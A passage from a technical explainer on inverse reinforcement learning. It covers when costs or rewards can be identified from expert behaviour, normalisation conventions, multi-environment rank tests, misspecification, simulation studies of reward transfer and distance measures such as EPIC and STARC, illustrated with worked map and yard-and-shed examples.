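Even with the right $\beta$, a finite sample may be far too small to estimate a cost that unlimited data would determine. In a thousand trips on each map, the expert goes by A about 47 times, wades on Map 2 about 18 times and, as before, almost certainly never takes B. These counts determine two of the three gaps fairly accurately, but the absence of B shows only that B costs at least about 6 more than E. The remaining candidates are roughly $(r,\;1+2r,\;4+6r)$ for any $r$ above −0.3, including (0, 1, 4) and (5, 11, 34). Choosing the weights that make the data most probable doesn't help, because a larger $r$ always makes the absence of B slightly more probable, so the estimate grows without limit.

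The experimenter should look for maps where the expert's options are closer in cost, because those choices would be far more useful. Suppose the expert also makes a thousand trips over a field, where it can cross either four road cells or one grass cell. The grass route costs 1 less, so the expert takes it about 73 per cent of the time. Together with the earlier trips, those choices determine the cost of road to within about 0.1 and the cost of water to within about 0.7, at 95 per cent confidence.

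The formula for $p(r)$ can be biased when actions have random results. Suppose the robot can take a road that costs 5 for certain or a ford that costs 0 or 10 with equal chances. The average costs are equal, so a noisy expert who cares about average cost would choose each half the time. Multiplying the chance of each outcome by $e^{-\text{cost}}$ instead gives the ford a weight of about 0.5 and the road a weight of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, which predicts that the expert takes the ford 99 per cent of the time. A learner who used this formula and saw an even split would conclude that the road costs about 0.7. Gleave and Toyer trace the bias to ordinary entropy, which also includes the randomness of the environment and so favours actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy measures only the randomness in the expert's own choices, given what the expert knew at the time. It is the right version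 for random environments, and it equals ordinary entropy on maps without randomness.

### What a single environment leaves open

With one weight per terrain, Map 1 left a line of solutions. If every state and action can have its own cost, more freedom remains, and Cao and colleagues describe it exactly. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the frequency with which a noisy expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, let $\lambda=1/\beta$, and let $T(s'|s,a)$ be the chance of reaching state $s'$. Pick any cost-to-go $J(s)$ for each state. In terms of costs, exactly one cost function has that cost-to-go and reproduces the expert's behaviour:

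$$c(s,a)=-\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+J(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,J(s').$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown costs. The action frequencies in each state must sum to 1, so they give only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ degrees of freedom in the costs, one for each state.

In the example of the robot with a yard and a shed, a noisy expert turns the inequalities on the costs into equations. This expert goes to the shed nine times in ten when in the yard and stays nine times in ten when in the shed, with $\lambda=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9. If the cost-to-go is again 50 in the yard and 20 in the shed, then for a perfect expert, staying in the yard could cost anything above 5 and leaving the shed anything above −25. For the noisy expert, these costs must be 7.3 and −22.7. The values 50 and 20 are still arbitrary, though, and changing them is potential shaping.

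In a single environment with known dynamics, discount and noise level, even unlimited behaviour identifies the cost only up to potential shaping. Economists had this result long before machine learning researchers did. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who worked on dynamic discrete choice, the study of repeated decisions with later consequences. A well-known example is John Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine.

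In those models the decision-maker always takes the option with the lowest total cost, without randomising. The total is the cost that the researcher tries to infer plus a random shock that only the decision-maker sees, such as a mechanic's free afternoon. Kang proves that if the shocks are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, where "cost" includes expected future costs. Once the scales match, the economists' model and the maximum entropy model produce the same behaviour in every state. On Map 1, an expert who wanders onto the grass out of carelessness would leave the same record as one who has a good private reason each time.

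### What normalisations assume

Researchers who need a single answer add a convention. The classical one in economics is to choose an anchor action and fix its reward in every state, usually at zero. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that it is enough to fix the average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy. The anchor is the special case in which that policy always takes the same action. If the policy takes every action with equal probability and the average is fixed at zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. A researcher can also fix the long-run value of the reference policy in each state.

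Kang's proof for the anchor starts with the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' frequencies, which gives the difference between their long-run values. Because the anchor action's immediate reward is known, this leaves an equation for the value of each state, with exactly one solution. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's long-run value then gives that action's immediate reward.

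Every row of the following table fits the noisy expert's behavior in the yard and shed perfectly. The last column shows which option would have the lower cost for a robot in the yard if someone locked the shed, so that trying to go there left the robot in the yard.

| Convention | Stay in yard | Go to shed | Stay in shed | Leave shed | Shed locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-to-go of 50 and 20 | 7.3 | 32.1 | 2.1 | −22.7 | wait |
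| Staying costs 0 | 0 | −22.0 | 0 | 22.0 | push at the door |
| Going or leaving costs 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | push at the door |
| Costs in each state sum to 0 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 | push at the door |
| Minus the logarithm of the frequency | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | push at the door |
| Cost depends only on the state, shed at 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | tie |

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is true of behaviour in the original environment, but behind a locked door the choice between waiting and pushing depends only on the immediate costs, which the convention set. A researcher who set the cost of staying to zero for convenience would predict that the expert pushes at the door forever.

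An anchor is safe under such changes only if its assumed cost is correct. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that domain knowledge can supply such an anchor, since an outside option may reasonably have zero immediate reward. Leaving a shop without buying anything is a plausible example. If the anchor's true cost varies between states in a way the researcher has missed, the estimated costs of all other actions will be wrong too.

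Some quantities don't depend on a convention. Starting in the yard, staying there for ever costs 22 more than going to the shed and staying there, and this holds in every row of the table. Shaping shifts the total of every policy by the same amount, so the shift cancels when we compare two policies. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this in general, and show that a researcher can compare policies by using the logarithm of the expert's frequencies as if it were the reward. This substitute also predicts how the expert would respond if an option were removed, such as a treatment from a doctor's menu, but it fails in general if the dynamics or the discount change. We can therefore use the record to predict the response to removing the door handle, which takes away an option, but not to locking the door, which changes the dynamics. The 22 is in units of noise, because the noise level was set to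 1 and can't be separated from the scale of the reward by observing behaviour.

The last row of the table assumes that the cost depends only on the state, which the data can contradict. Under this assumption, the choices in the yard and the choices in the shed each determine the difference between the two states' cost-to-go. Here the two calculations agree, and a step in the yard costs 2.4 more than a step in the shed. A perfect expert's choices showed only that it costs at least as much. If the expert stayed in the shed eight times in ten instead of nine, the calculations would disagree and no state-only cost would fit the expert's choices. Cao and colleagues point out that most observed policies will fail this test, because there is an equation for every state and action but only one unknown per state.

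Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Justin Fu and co-workers in 2017, tries to learn the division between reward and potential instead of setting it by convention. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, using a score that adds a reward part to the discounted change in a potential. Kang's analysis shows that if training succeeds completely, the total score equals the logarithm of the expert's frequencies, as in the fifth row of the table, which could also be found by counting the expert's choices. The reward part remains ambiguous, and so can't be trusted, unless the true reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered, and training reaches its exact optimum.

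### The same expert somewhere else

The locked door was a problem for prediction, but observing the expert's behaviour there would let the learner recover all four costs, up to a constant added to every one of them. When the door is locked, waiting and pushing both leave the robot in the yard, so the two actions differ only in immediate cost, and the learner can calculate that difference from the ratio of their frequencies. The learner can then compare this with the expert's behaviour when the door was open to work out how much the expert valued being in the shed.

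Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about observing two noisy experts who share a reward but differ in their discount factor or transition probabilities. The shared reward can be written in terms of each environment's unknown values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for every state and action, with only two unknowns per state. If the environments are different enough, either no reward fits both experts or the reward is determined up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call such environments value-distinguishing, but their definition is awkward to check because it refers to all possible value functions.

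Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a calculation. For actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$, stack the transition tables of the two environments into one matrix and count its independent rows, a number called the rank. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

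With two states, the matrix must have rank 3. Two environments, one with an open door and the other with a locked door, give rank 3. Two identical environments give rank 2 because the second adds no information. Extra experts add blocks to the matrix.

Observing two experts who differ only in their discount factors can be enough. The test is whether the differences between the actions' transition tables have rank $n-1$, and the yard-and-shed example passes it. An impatient expert gives less weight to where an action leads, so comparison with a patient expert separates the immediate reward from the future. Rolland and colleagues note that the same test decides whether one expert suffices when the reward depends on the state alone. In practice, it can be hard to find two people with identical costs and different, known discount factors. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount as known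 because inferring it from choices requires additional assumptions or data.

A deadline can also narrow the set, even with only one expert. The expert's choices on the last step depend only on immediate rewards and any known final reward. With two steps left, they also depend on the rewards of the next step. Cao and colleagues extend a result of Kim and co-workers to show that these choices can identify the reward up to a constant if it doesn't change over time. In a deterministic environment where the expert can stay put at the start and reach every state within $d$ steps, a deadline of $d+1$ steps is long enough. For the yard and shed, that is two steps. The learner then needs many short recordings of the same task, whereas without a deadline it would need only one long recording.

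Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. A door that sticks once in a thousand attempts differs enough from an open door to make the rank 3, but the two records would look nearly the same, so small errors in the frequencies would cause large errors in the estimated costs. Rolland and colleagues warn that errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, and they give a separate condition for that case. Large costs also make estimation difficult. Under the first row of the table, pushing at the locked door costs 24.8 more than waiting, so the expert would push about once in 59 billion steps.

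Some rewards stay hidden however many experts we watch. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the expert can't influence. Whether the expert loves or hates rain, that preference adds the same amount to the total cost of every policy, so no behaviour in any such environment reflects it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, when a variable like this is present. They list inventory control, customer demand and stock prices among the areas where such variables are common. A planner that can't influence the weather either doesn't need to know how the expert feels about rain, but someone who wants to explain the expert has no way to find out.

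Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features makes identification easier, especially when there are few features. If no weighting of the features gives every step the same reward, the uncertainty about an added constant also disappears, and the learner can recover the weights exactly. Maps 1 and 2 allow exact recovery for a related reason. The trips end and the routes differ in length, so adding a constant to every cell would change the frequencies.

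### Asking the perfect expert better questions

A perfect expert gives no frequencies, so a second map adds much less. On Map 2 the expert takes the road, which shows only that $w\ge 6r$. The weights (1, 100, 6.5) still fit both maps, and as we saw, MMP's weights move only to (0.5, 2, 4).

A series of maps can narrow the set further if the expert's choice changes partway through. For example, each map might let the expert cross one water cell or take a road that is longer than in the previous map. If the expert takes a road of nine cells but prefers the water to a road of eleven, a water cell costs between 9 and 11 times as much as a road cell. The learner has measured this ratio without any noise, by finding where the expert becomes indifferent.

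Amin and Singh build an algorithm on such points. They assume that the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, that the expert acts perfectly, that rewards depend only on the state, and that the process never ends. The algorithm first finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament. It pairs the states and lets the expert stay or swap within each pair, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. For each remaining state, it then offers the expert a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise.

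Suppose the states are road, grass and water, with the usual costs of 1, 3 and 10 per step. An even gamble between road and water costs 5.5 per step on average, so the expert stays on the grass. When the probability of water, $\alpha$, is lowered to 0.25, the gamble costs 3.25 and the expert still stays. The expert takes the gamble at 0.125, where it costs 2.125, and at 0.1875, where it costs 2.69. After these four questions, the learner has narrowed the cost of grass to between 2.69 and 3.25, on a scale where road is 1 and water is 10. Each further question halves the interval.

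The algorithm runs these searches for all states at once, so the number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ states and an error of $\epsilon$. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven rounds of gambles. The result is still determined only up to a scale factor and an added constant, which is unavoidable in this setting.

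Amin and Singh concede that few experimenters have such power. An experimenter with a limited stock of environments can choose greedily, each time picking the one that removes the most volume from the consistent set in the worst case. If the best strategy achieves some reduction in $n$ experiments, the greedy one comes within $\epsilon$ of that reduction in about $n\ln(V/\epsilon)$ experiments, where $V$ bounds the initial volume. This guarantee is relative to the best strategy for the same environments, which may itself leave some costs undetermined. For example, if no environment compares grass with water, directly or through other terrains, it may remain unknown which has the higher cost.

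An experimenter can often arrange known payments more easily than new landscapes. If the experimenter charges a toll for route E on Map 1, the perfect expert stays on E while the toll is below 3 and moves to A when it is higher, so the experimenter can find the gap of 3 by repeatedly halving the range of possible tolls. With A closed, the expert switches to B at a toll of 15, and the experimenter doesn't have to wait through three million trips to learn this. On Map 2, the expert switches from the road to the water when the road toll passes 4. These are the same three gaps that the noisy expert revealed, and they determine (1, 3, 10), including its scale, because the toll is in known units.

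*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies essentially this setting. A person's reward in each task is the sum of a known reward for that task and a hidden reward that stays the same across tasks. In their driving example, the known part rewards completing a parallel park, and the hidden part covers things like not boxing in the neighbouring cars. If the learner may choose the tasks, about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations determine the hidden reward to accuracy $\epsilon$, up to a constant. The number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states, because one task can adjust the reward in every state at once.

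In most applications, the learner doesn't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues let an adversary choose them and count the learner's mistakes, which are tasks where its policy falls short of the person's by more than $\epsilon$. The learner encloses all the candidate weights in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and plans with the weights at its centre. After each mistake it receives a demonstration, which rules out everything on one side of a plane through the centre, and it encloses the remaining candidates in a smaller ellipsoid. Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ for $d$ weights, a reduction of at least about 12 per cent for three terrains. Once the volume is small enough, the learner can no longer fall short by more than $\epsilon$, so the total number of mistakes is at most of the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, however many tasks arrive.

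The bound limits the number of mistakes but does not guarantee that the learner identifies the reward. If every task is Map 1, the learner needs at most one demonstration, which it then imitates perfectly without ever finding out whether grass or water is worse. The guarantee is attractive for a robot that may ask for help, provided a single mistake is tolerable, because not knowing the weights can hurt its performance only when a new task depends on them, and then it gets a correction.

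### What more environments cannot settle

All these theorems assume that the learner knows the rule that turns costs into behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a learner cannot infer both the rule and the costs from behaviour alone, even with unlimited data and a preference for simple explanations.

Suppose an expert has costs of (−1, −3, −10) and always picks the route with the *highest* total. On Map 1 the totals are −6, −9 and −21, so this perverse expert takes E, as an expert who minimises costs of (1, 3, 10) would. Reversing both the costs and the rule leaves the choice unchanged on every map. Adding noise doesn't distinguish the two experts, since the frequencies depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the weights, and a negative $\beta$ with negative weights gives the same product. A third expert may care about nothing and habitually take the route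 with the lowest total under (1, 3, 10). Simplicity favours the sensible account only slightly, because the perverse one differs from it by two minus signs.

A learner can discard the perverse explanation by assuming only that the expert leans towards lower costs. Hardly any researcher would object, since people do not systematically pursue what they hate, but the assumption comes from outside the data. A toll can test it, because a perverse expert should seek the toll out, but only if the learner already knows that the expert dislikes paying. The learner therefore has to know at least one thing that the expert wants.

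Milder errors are harder to dismiss because they are plausible. Suppose water costs the expert 10 per cell, but the expert always sees twice as much of it as there is. The expert will behave on every map as if water cost 20, and the learner will infer (1, 3, 20) without finding any contradiction. That estimate is right for imitating or predicting the expert, but a robot meant to serve the expert's interests should use 10 for water, because with 20 it would drive 15 cells of road to avoid one cell of water. Evidence about how the expert perceives water would have to come from something other than the expert's routes.

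Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, study how wrong the assumed rule can be before the learned reward is too far from the true one. They count a learned reward as close enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true one, or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order. They find that the assumption of a perfect expert is highly sensitive to error, Boltzmann rationality tolerates at least moderate error, and the maximum causal entropy model lies in between. In the maps example, assuming the wrong $\beta$ is harmless if the true $\beta$ is the same everywhere, because the error only rescales the weights.

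None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Suppose an expert can cross one grass cell now at a cost of 3, or one water cell three steps later at a cost of 10, with no other costs. If the expert's discount factor is 0.5, the discounted cost of the water is $10\times0.125=1.25$, so the expert chooses the water. A learner who assumes no discounting concludes that water costs less than grass. Skalse and Abate remark that researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Their results assume unlimited data and treat any two rewards as either equivalent or not, so they don't show how large the error is when the discount factor is slightly wrong.

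One answer is to model people more accurately, for instance by allowing them to discount the near future too steeply. Skalse and Abate support such work but expect some error to remain in almost any real application. Extra observations can expose part of that error. The learner inferred the weights (−0.14, 0.71, 7.14) from the expert who was twice as careful on Map 2. Those weights predict that the expert will usually take the road on the field with four road cells or one grass cell. The expert usually takes the grass, so the learner can tell that something in the model is wrong. The same check would not expose the error for the perverse expert, and no field would expose it for the expert who sees double.

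## Simulations in which the true cost is known

The experimenter chooses the true cost in a simulation, unlike in a study of a living driver. A program generates the expert's behaviour under that cost, an algorithm learns a cost from the behaviour, and the experimenter measures two errors. The behavioural error is the difference between the learner's choices and the expert's, and the cost error is the difference between the learned cost and the true one. Many studies also test transfer by giving the learned cost to a planner in a new environment. The experimenter uses the true cost to compute how much worse this planner does than one given the true cost from the start. The example in which MMP imitated the expert perfectly on Map 1 and then failed on Map 2 was a transfer test small enough to do by hand.

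### Matching the choices without finding the weights

The software package econirl infers rewards from sequences of choices. In its documentation, *Gridworld navigation* (2026) describes a test on an 8 × 8 "taxi" grid. An agent starts in one corner and heads for the opposite corner, and at each step it can move in four directions or stay where it is. Its true reward has three parts: −0.1 for each step before the goal, a bonus of 10 for any move that ends at the goal, and a small penalty that grows with the distance still to go. The expert chooses actions with Boltzmann noise and a discount factor of 0.95. Each algorithm receives 500 recordings of 20 steps, and the test runs three times.

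Two methods from economics, NFXP and MPEC, reproduced the expert's choice probabilities almost exactly. Both look for the reward parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. NFXP solves the decision process again for each candidate set of parameters, while MPEC solves for the parameters and the values of the cells together. Their distance from the true probabilities was 0.0004, so they put roughly four choices in ten thousand on the wrong action. The distance for behaviour cloning was 0.13. Of the seven machine learning methods that infer a reward, only one did better than cloning, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning had a distance of 0.26. Several of the seven had not converged by their own criteria, so their results may partly reflect how long they ran.

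Despite the near-perfect match, econirl leaves the estimated parameters out of its results, because the data cannot separate them. The expert chooses by comparing actions, so a learner depends on how the features differ between the actions available in the same cell. The step penalty is the same for all five actions, and so is the distance penalty, which depends only on the present cell. Only the bonus differs between actions, and only in the cells next to the goal. The matrix of differences therefore has a single nonzero column and rank 1, even though the matrix of the three features has rank 3.

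If the expert made only one choice, the learner could estimate only the bonus. But the expert also compares the cells that the actions lead to, and the value of each cell includes the penalties still to come. econirl's conclusion that the step and distance features "cancel out of every choice probability" is therefore true only of the immediate rewards. Unlimited data would reveal the distance weight, but the 10,000 recorded steps may be too few, because moving one cell closer to the goal changes the penalty by only about 0.006 per step.

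The parameters are still not separately identifiable, because one combination of them never affects a choice. Add $t$ to the reward for each step and $0.95t$ to the bonus. As econirl's formula is written, the agent goes on collecting the bonus for as long as it stays at the goal. If it enters the goal on its $n$th move, its total reward changes by

$$t\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})+\gamma t\,(\gamma^{n-1}+\gamma^{n}+\dots)=\frac{t}{1-\gamma}=20t.$$

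Every path gains the same 20t, including paths that never reach the goal, so the expert's choices stay the same. With $t=1$, the step penalty of 0.1 becomes a reward of 0.9 and the bonus becomes 10.95. An estimate with these values would match the choices as well as the truth does, and a reader would conclude that the expert enjoys every step of the journey. (If the agent collected the bonus only on arrival, the bonus would have to rise by $19t$ instead of $0.95t$, but one combination would still be free.)

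econirl also omits its transfer results, on the grounds that transferring an unidentified reward means little. Such a test could nevertheless show how much harm the ambiguity does. Suppose that in a new task the trip ends at the goal, so the agent can collect the bonus only once. Leaving out the small distance penalty, an agent beside the goal truly earns 9.9 by entering and −2 by waiting forever. Under the alternative parameters, entering is worth 11.85 and waiting is worth 18, so a planner that used them would stand next to the goal and never go in.

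### Adding environments

Amin and Singh tested their greedy method of choosing environments on mazes of 10 × 10 cells. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. The learner saw a perfect expert's complete policy in each maze and had to estimate all 100 rewards. The cost error was the largest error in any cell's estimated reward, averaged over 20 simulations.

With a single maze, the learner used Ng and Russell's linear program to pick a reward. Amin and Singh tried 100 random mazes with a range of penalties $\lambda$, and even the best combination of maze and $\lambda$ had an error above 5. Yet the expert's policy was optimal under every estimate, because the linear program considers only rewards that make it optimal. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 when the learner chose each maze greedily and 0.97 under the better of two random methods. With an error of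 0.27, the learner can still tell every cell worth 1 from the worthless ones, but with an error of 0.97 it may miss such a cell almost entirely. The greedy method needed 16 mazes to reach the error that the better random method reached after 25.

Rolland and colleagues ran simulations with noisy experts, assuming that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. They generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair passed the rank test for recovering the reward up to a constant. A 100-cell grid also passed when the agent slipped 20 per cent of the time in one environment and 40 per cent in the other, and the learner recovered the reward there, as the theorem predicts.

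In the windy grid, a more structured environment, the state includes the wind's direction, which the agent can't influence, so no number of experts can reveal the whole reward. But after the learner had seen four experts under different wind patterns, further experts added nothing, and a planner that used the learned reward under a new wind pattern found the optimal policy. The learned cost still contained an error, but the error no longer affected any decision that depended on the wind pattern.

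Their other example is a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. The rank was 552, well short of the 799 needed to recover an unrestricted reward, but predictions for a third, much more volatile firm were still correct. Rolland and colleagues then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment. With only three weights to find, the learner recovered them exactly, as 1, 1 and −1. We can read these weights as the firm's real trade-offs only because the experimenters had built the true reward from those three quantities alone.

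### Measured transfer

Fu and co-workers' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning helped make transfer a common goal of reward learning. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as motivated by changes in dynamics rather than by direct imitation. On econirl's grid, the method did not reach a transfer test. None of its three runs converged, and its distance from the expert's choice probabilities was 0.62.

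Transfer can fail badly even when two training environments pass the rank test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct an example with two states, where the true reward is 1 per step in one state and 0 in the other. In one training environment, the agent's actions do not affect its next state. In the other, one action has a slight effect in one state. Both experts therefore choose almost at random, and a reward with the wrong sign explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions have a large effect, a planner that uses the reversed reward falls short of the optimum by about 4.81. The discount factor is 0.9, so the maximum possible return is 10, excluding the bonus that the model gives for random choice.

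Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank test with a measure of how different the two environments are. In each environment, the reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged form a subspace, and the measure is an angle $\theta$ between the two subspaces. The rank test determines only whether $\theta$ is zero. Their bound on the transfer error is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound.

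They tested this on a windy grid with one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. The wind's strength, meaning the chance that it pushes the agent an extra cell, ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, and the learner had between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each expert. Stronger wind made the angle larger. It also reduced both the cost error and the loss in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but the effects of the actions shifted round. This matches the theory, which predicts that the two errors fall together when the environments differ enough.

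In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compare learned rewards with direct imitation. They generated sets of ten training environments with 20 states and 5 actions and gave each method 100 demonstrations. They then tested each method in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst loss. In the "uniform" sets, a reward learned in one environment transfers poorly to all the others. In the "mixed" sets, it transfers well to some and poorly to others.

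| Method | Environments used | Worst loss × 100, uniform sets | Worst loss × 100, mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, most informative environment each time | up to ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward learning, environments in rotation | ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, an imitation method built for varying dynamics | several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learning | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |

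With only one training environment, copying the expert's actions transferred better than learning the expert's reward. This counts against the usual argument that a reward is worth learning because it transfers. A planner in a new environment acts on the whole learned reward, including the parts that the training environment left undetermined, and it can exploit errors there that never affected the original behaviour. With several training environments, learned rewards did much better than copying in the uniform sets. In the mixed sets, the learner also had to choose its environments well, because learning a reward from environments in rotation was barely better than copying.

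Villin and colleagues also tested sets of 100 small mazes, where the expert could earn rewards at three goals. A learner that chose the most informative maze each time did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The first learner often chose mazes with no path to any goal. When an open area was walled off from all the goals, the expert wandered at random, so the learner could conclude that the cells there were all worth the same. A demonstration in which the expert reached a goal could not have shown this as directly, because the expert would have been moving toward that goal.

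In a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations, Hao and colleagues found that a lower reward error did not always go with better transfer. The learner had demonstrations from one environment and had to treat patients in another with different dynamics. The standard method, which learns a reward and then plans with it, had an average squared reward error of 5.63 and a loss of 0.171 in the new environment. A variant that jointly corrects the reward and the values of treatments in the new environment had a higher reward error, 18.62, but a slightly smaller loss, 0.168. A third method, which learns both jointly from the start, had the same loss of 0.168 with a reward error of 4.76.

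Hao and colleagues attribute the large error to their anchor action, giving no treatment, because a poor estimate of its value distorted every recovered reward. Ranking the three methods by reward error would have put last a method that produced one of the two best policies.

### How to measure an error in the cost

The ordinary distance between two weight vectors has the same weakness. The weights (10, 30, 100) are about 94 away from the true weights (1, 3, 10), yet they produce the right route on every map. The weights (1, 3, 4) are only 6 away, but with them the robot goes through the water on Map 2. Dividing each vector by its length removes the effect of scale, but two equivalent cost functions can still look very different because of potential shaping.

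*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), by Adam Gleave and co-authors, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both. It replaces each cost function with a standard version,

$$C(s,a,s')=c(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,c(s',A,S')-c(s,A,S')-\gamma\,c(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If someone adds a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the cost, the averages subtract it again, so the standard version doesn't change. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation ignores scale and added constants. The distance is 0 for equivalent costs and 1 for exactly opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this a pseudometric, because two different functions can be at distance zero.

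In Gleave and co-authors' experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well a planner would do with the learned reward, even in environments that the learner had not seen. But EPIC's formula also evaluates the reward for combinations of state, action and next state that never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward can be inaccurate for these combinations because they were not in its training data.

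*STARC* (2023), by Joar Skalse and co-authors, calls a distance sound if a small value guarantees a small loss from planning with the wrong reward, and proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound. For example, two cost functions could rank the yard and the shed in opposite orders, but both assign a cost of 1,000 to choosing to stay in the yard and ending up in the shed. That transition never happens, so its cost affects no decision, but the shared 1,000 pushes the correlation close to 1 and the EPIC distance close to 0.

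The distances in *STARC* use the environment's actual transitions. One version fixes a reference policy, computes its cost-to-go $V$, and replaces the cost of each action with

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s),$$

which measures how much worse the action is than following the reference policy. It then divides by the overall size of these numbers and compares the results. This removes shaping, scale and any redistribution of cost between the possible results of an action.

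Two of the cost functions that fit the noisy expert in the yard and shed example are (7.3, 32.1, 2.1, −22.7) and (1.1, −1.1, −1.1, 1.1). With a reference policy that chooses at random, the formula turns both into (1.1, −1.1, −1.1, 1.1), so their STARC distance is 0. Their EPIC distance is about 0.92 if we weight all combinations of state, action and next state equally. The two functions lead to the same decisions until someone locks the door. EPIC detects this difference because it includes the case where the robot tries to go to the shed and stays in the yard. A STARC distance of zero, computed in the training environment, therefore doesn't show that a cost will transfer.

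If a reward must transfer to arbitrary new dynamics, the error measure should count any difference due to shaping as error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, remove only an added constant before they compare rewards. They can keep the scale because their methods take the expert's noise level as known.

### What the experimenter has already settled

In all these simulations, the experimenter also chooses how the expert turns rewards into actions, and the main algorithms assume the same rule. Amin and Singh's expert never errs, and their learner relies on that. In the later transfer studies, the experts' choices contain exactly the kind of noise that the learners assume, usually at a known level. Villin and colleagues prove that assuming the wrong noise level adds an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model, but the proof doesn't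 establish how far that is for a real driver or doctor. The simulations are therefore best at showing failures. If an algorithm can't recover the cost under these conditions, better data of the same kind won't help. If it succeeds, the success may depend on conditions that no real expert meets.

The learners also have every feature they need. Most of these studies allow a separate reward for each state or action, and the investment model uses the same three quantities that generated the behaviour. With real terrain, someone has to choose the features and may leave one out. Suppose flat grass costs 1 per cell and a slope adds 2, but all the grass on Maps 1 and 2 is steep and the engineer didn't record slope. A learner with unlimited data from a noisy expert would recover (1, 3, 10) and predict every choice on both maps correctly. Now suppose a new map offers a choice between five road cells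 and two cells of flat grass. The robot would estimate that the grass costs 6 and take the road, which costs 5, even though the true cost of the grass is 2.

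## What can be read from weights learned from robots, people and language models

A researcher who learns a cost from a real driver or commuter has no true cost to compare it with. The researcher can still test whether the learned cost predicts routes outside the training data, or judge whether the costs make sense, but a cost function can pass either check and fail the other.

### Robots that learned from drawn routes

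Ratliff and colleagues found such a case in their first experiments with MMP. A helicopter had scanned the terrain with a laser, and each cell of the map had features such as height, colour and reflectance. MMP learned weights from a teacher's routes, then planned routes in a region held back from training. For comparison, a trainer labelled some regions as low, medium or high in cost, and a regression extended these labels to the rest of the map. The trainer knew how the planner worked, had already seen MMP's cost maps, and could retrain after looking at the results. The regression's cost map looked right, but the routes planned with it matched the teacher's much less well than MMP's did.

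Labels like these rank terrains but don't establish how much more one costs than another. The trainer set "low" and "high" to the lowest and highest costs the planner accepted, and tried several values for "medium". The planner adds up the costs of many cells, so its plan depends on the ratios between these values. The weights (1, 3, 4) ranked the terrains correctly but failed on Map 2 because their ratios were wrong.

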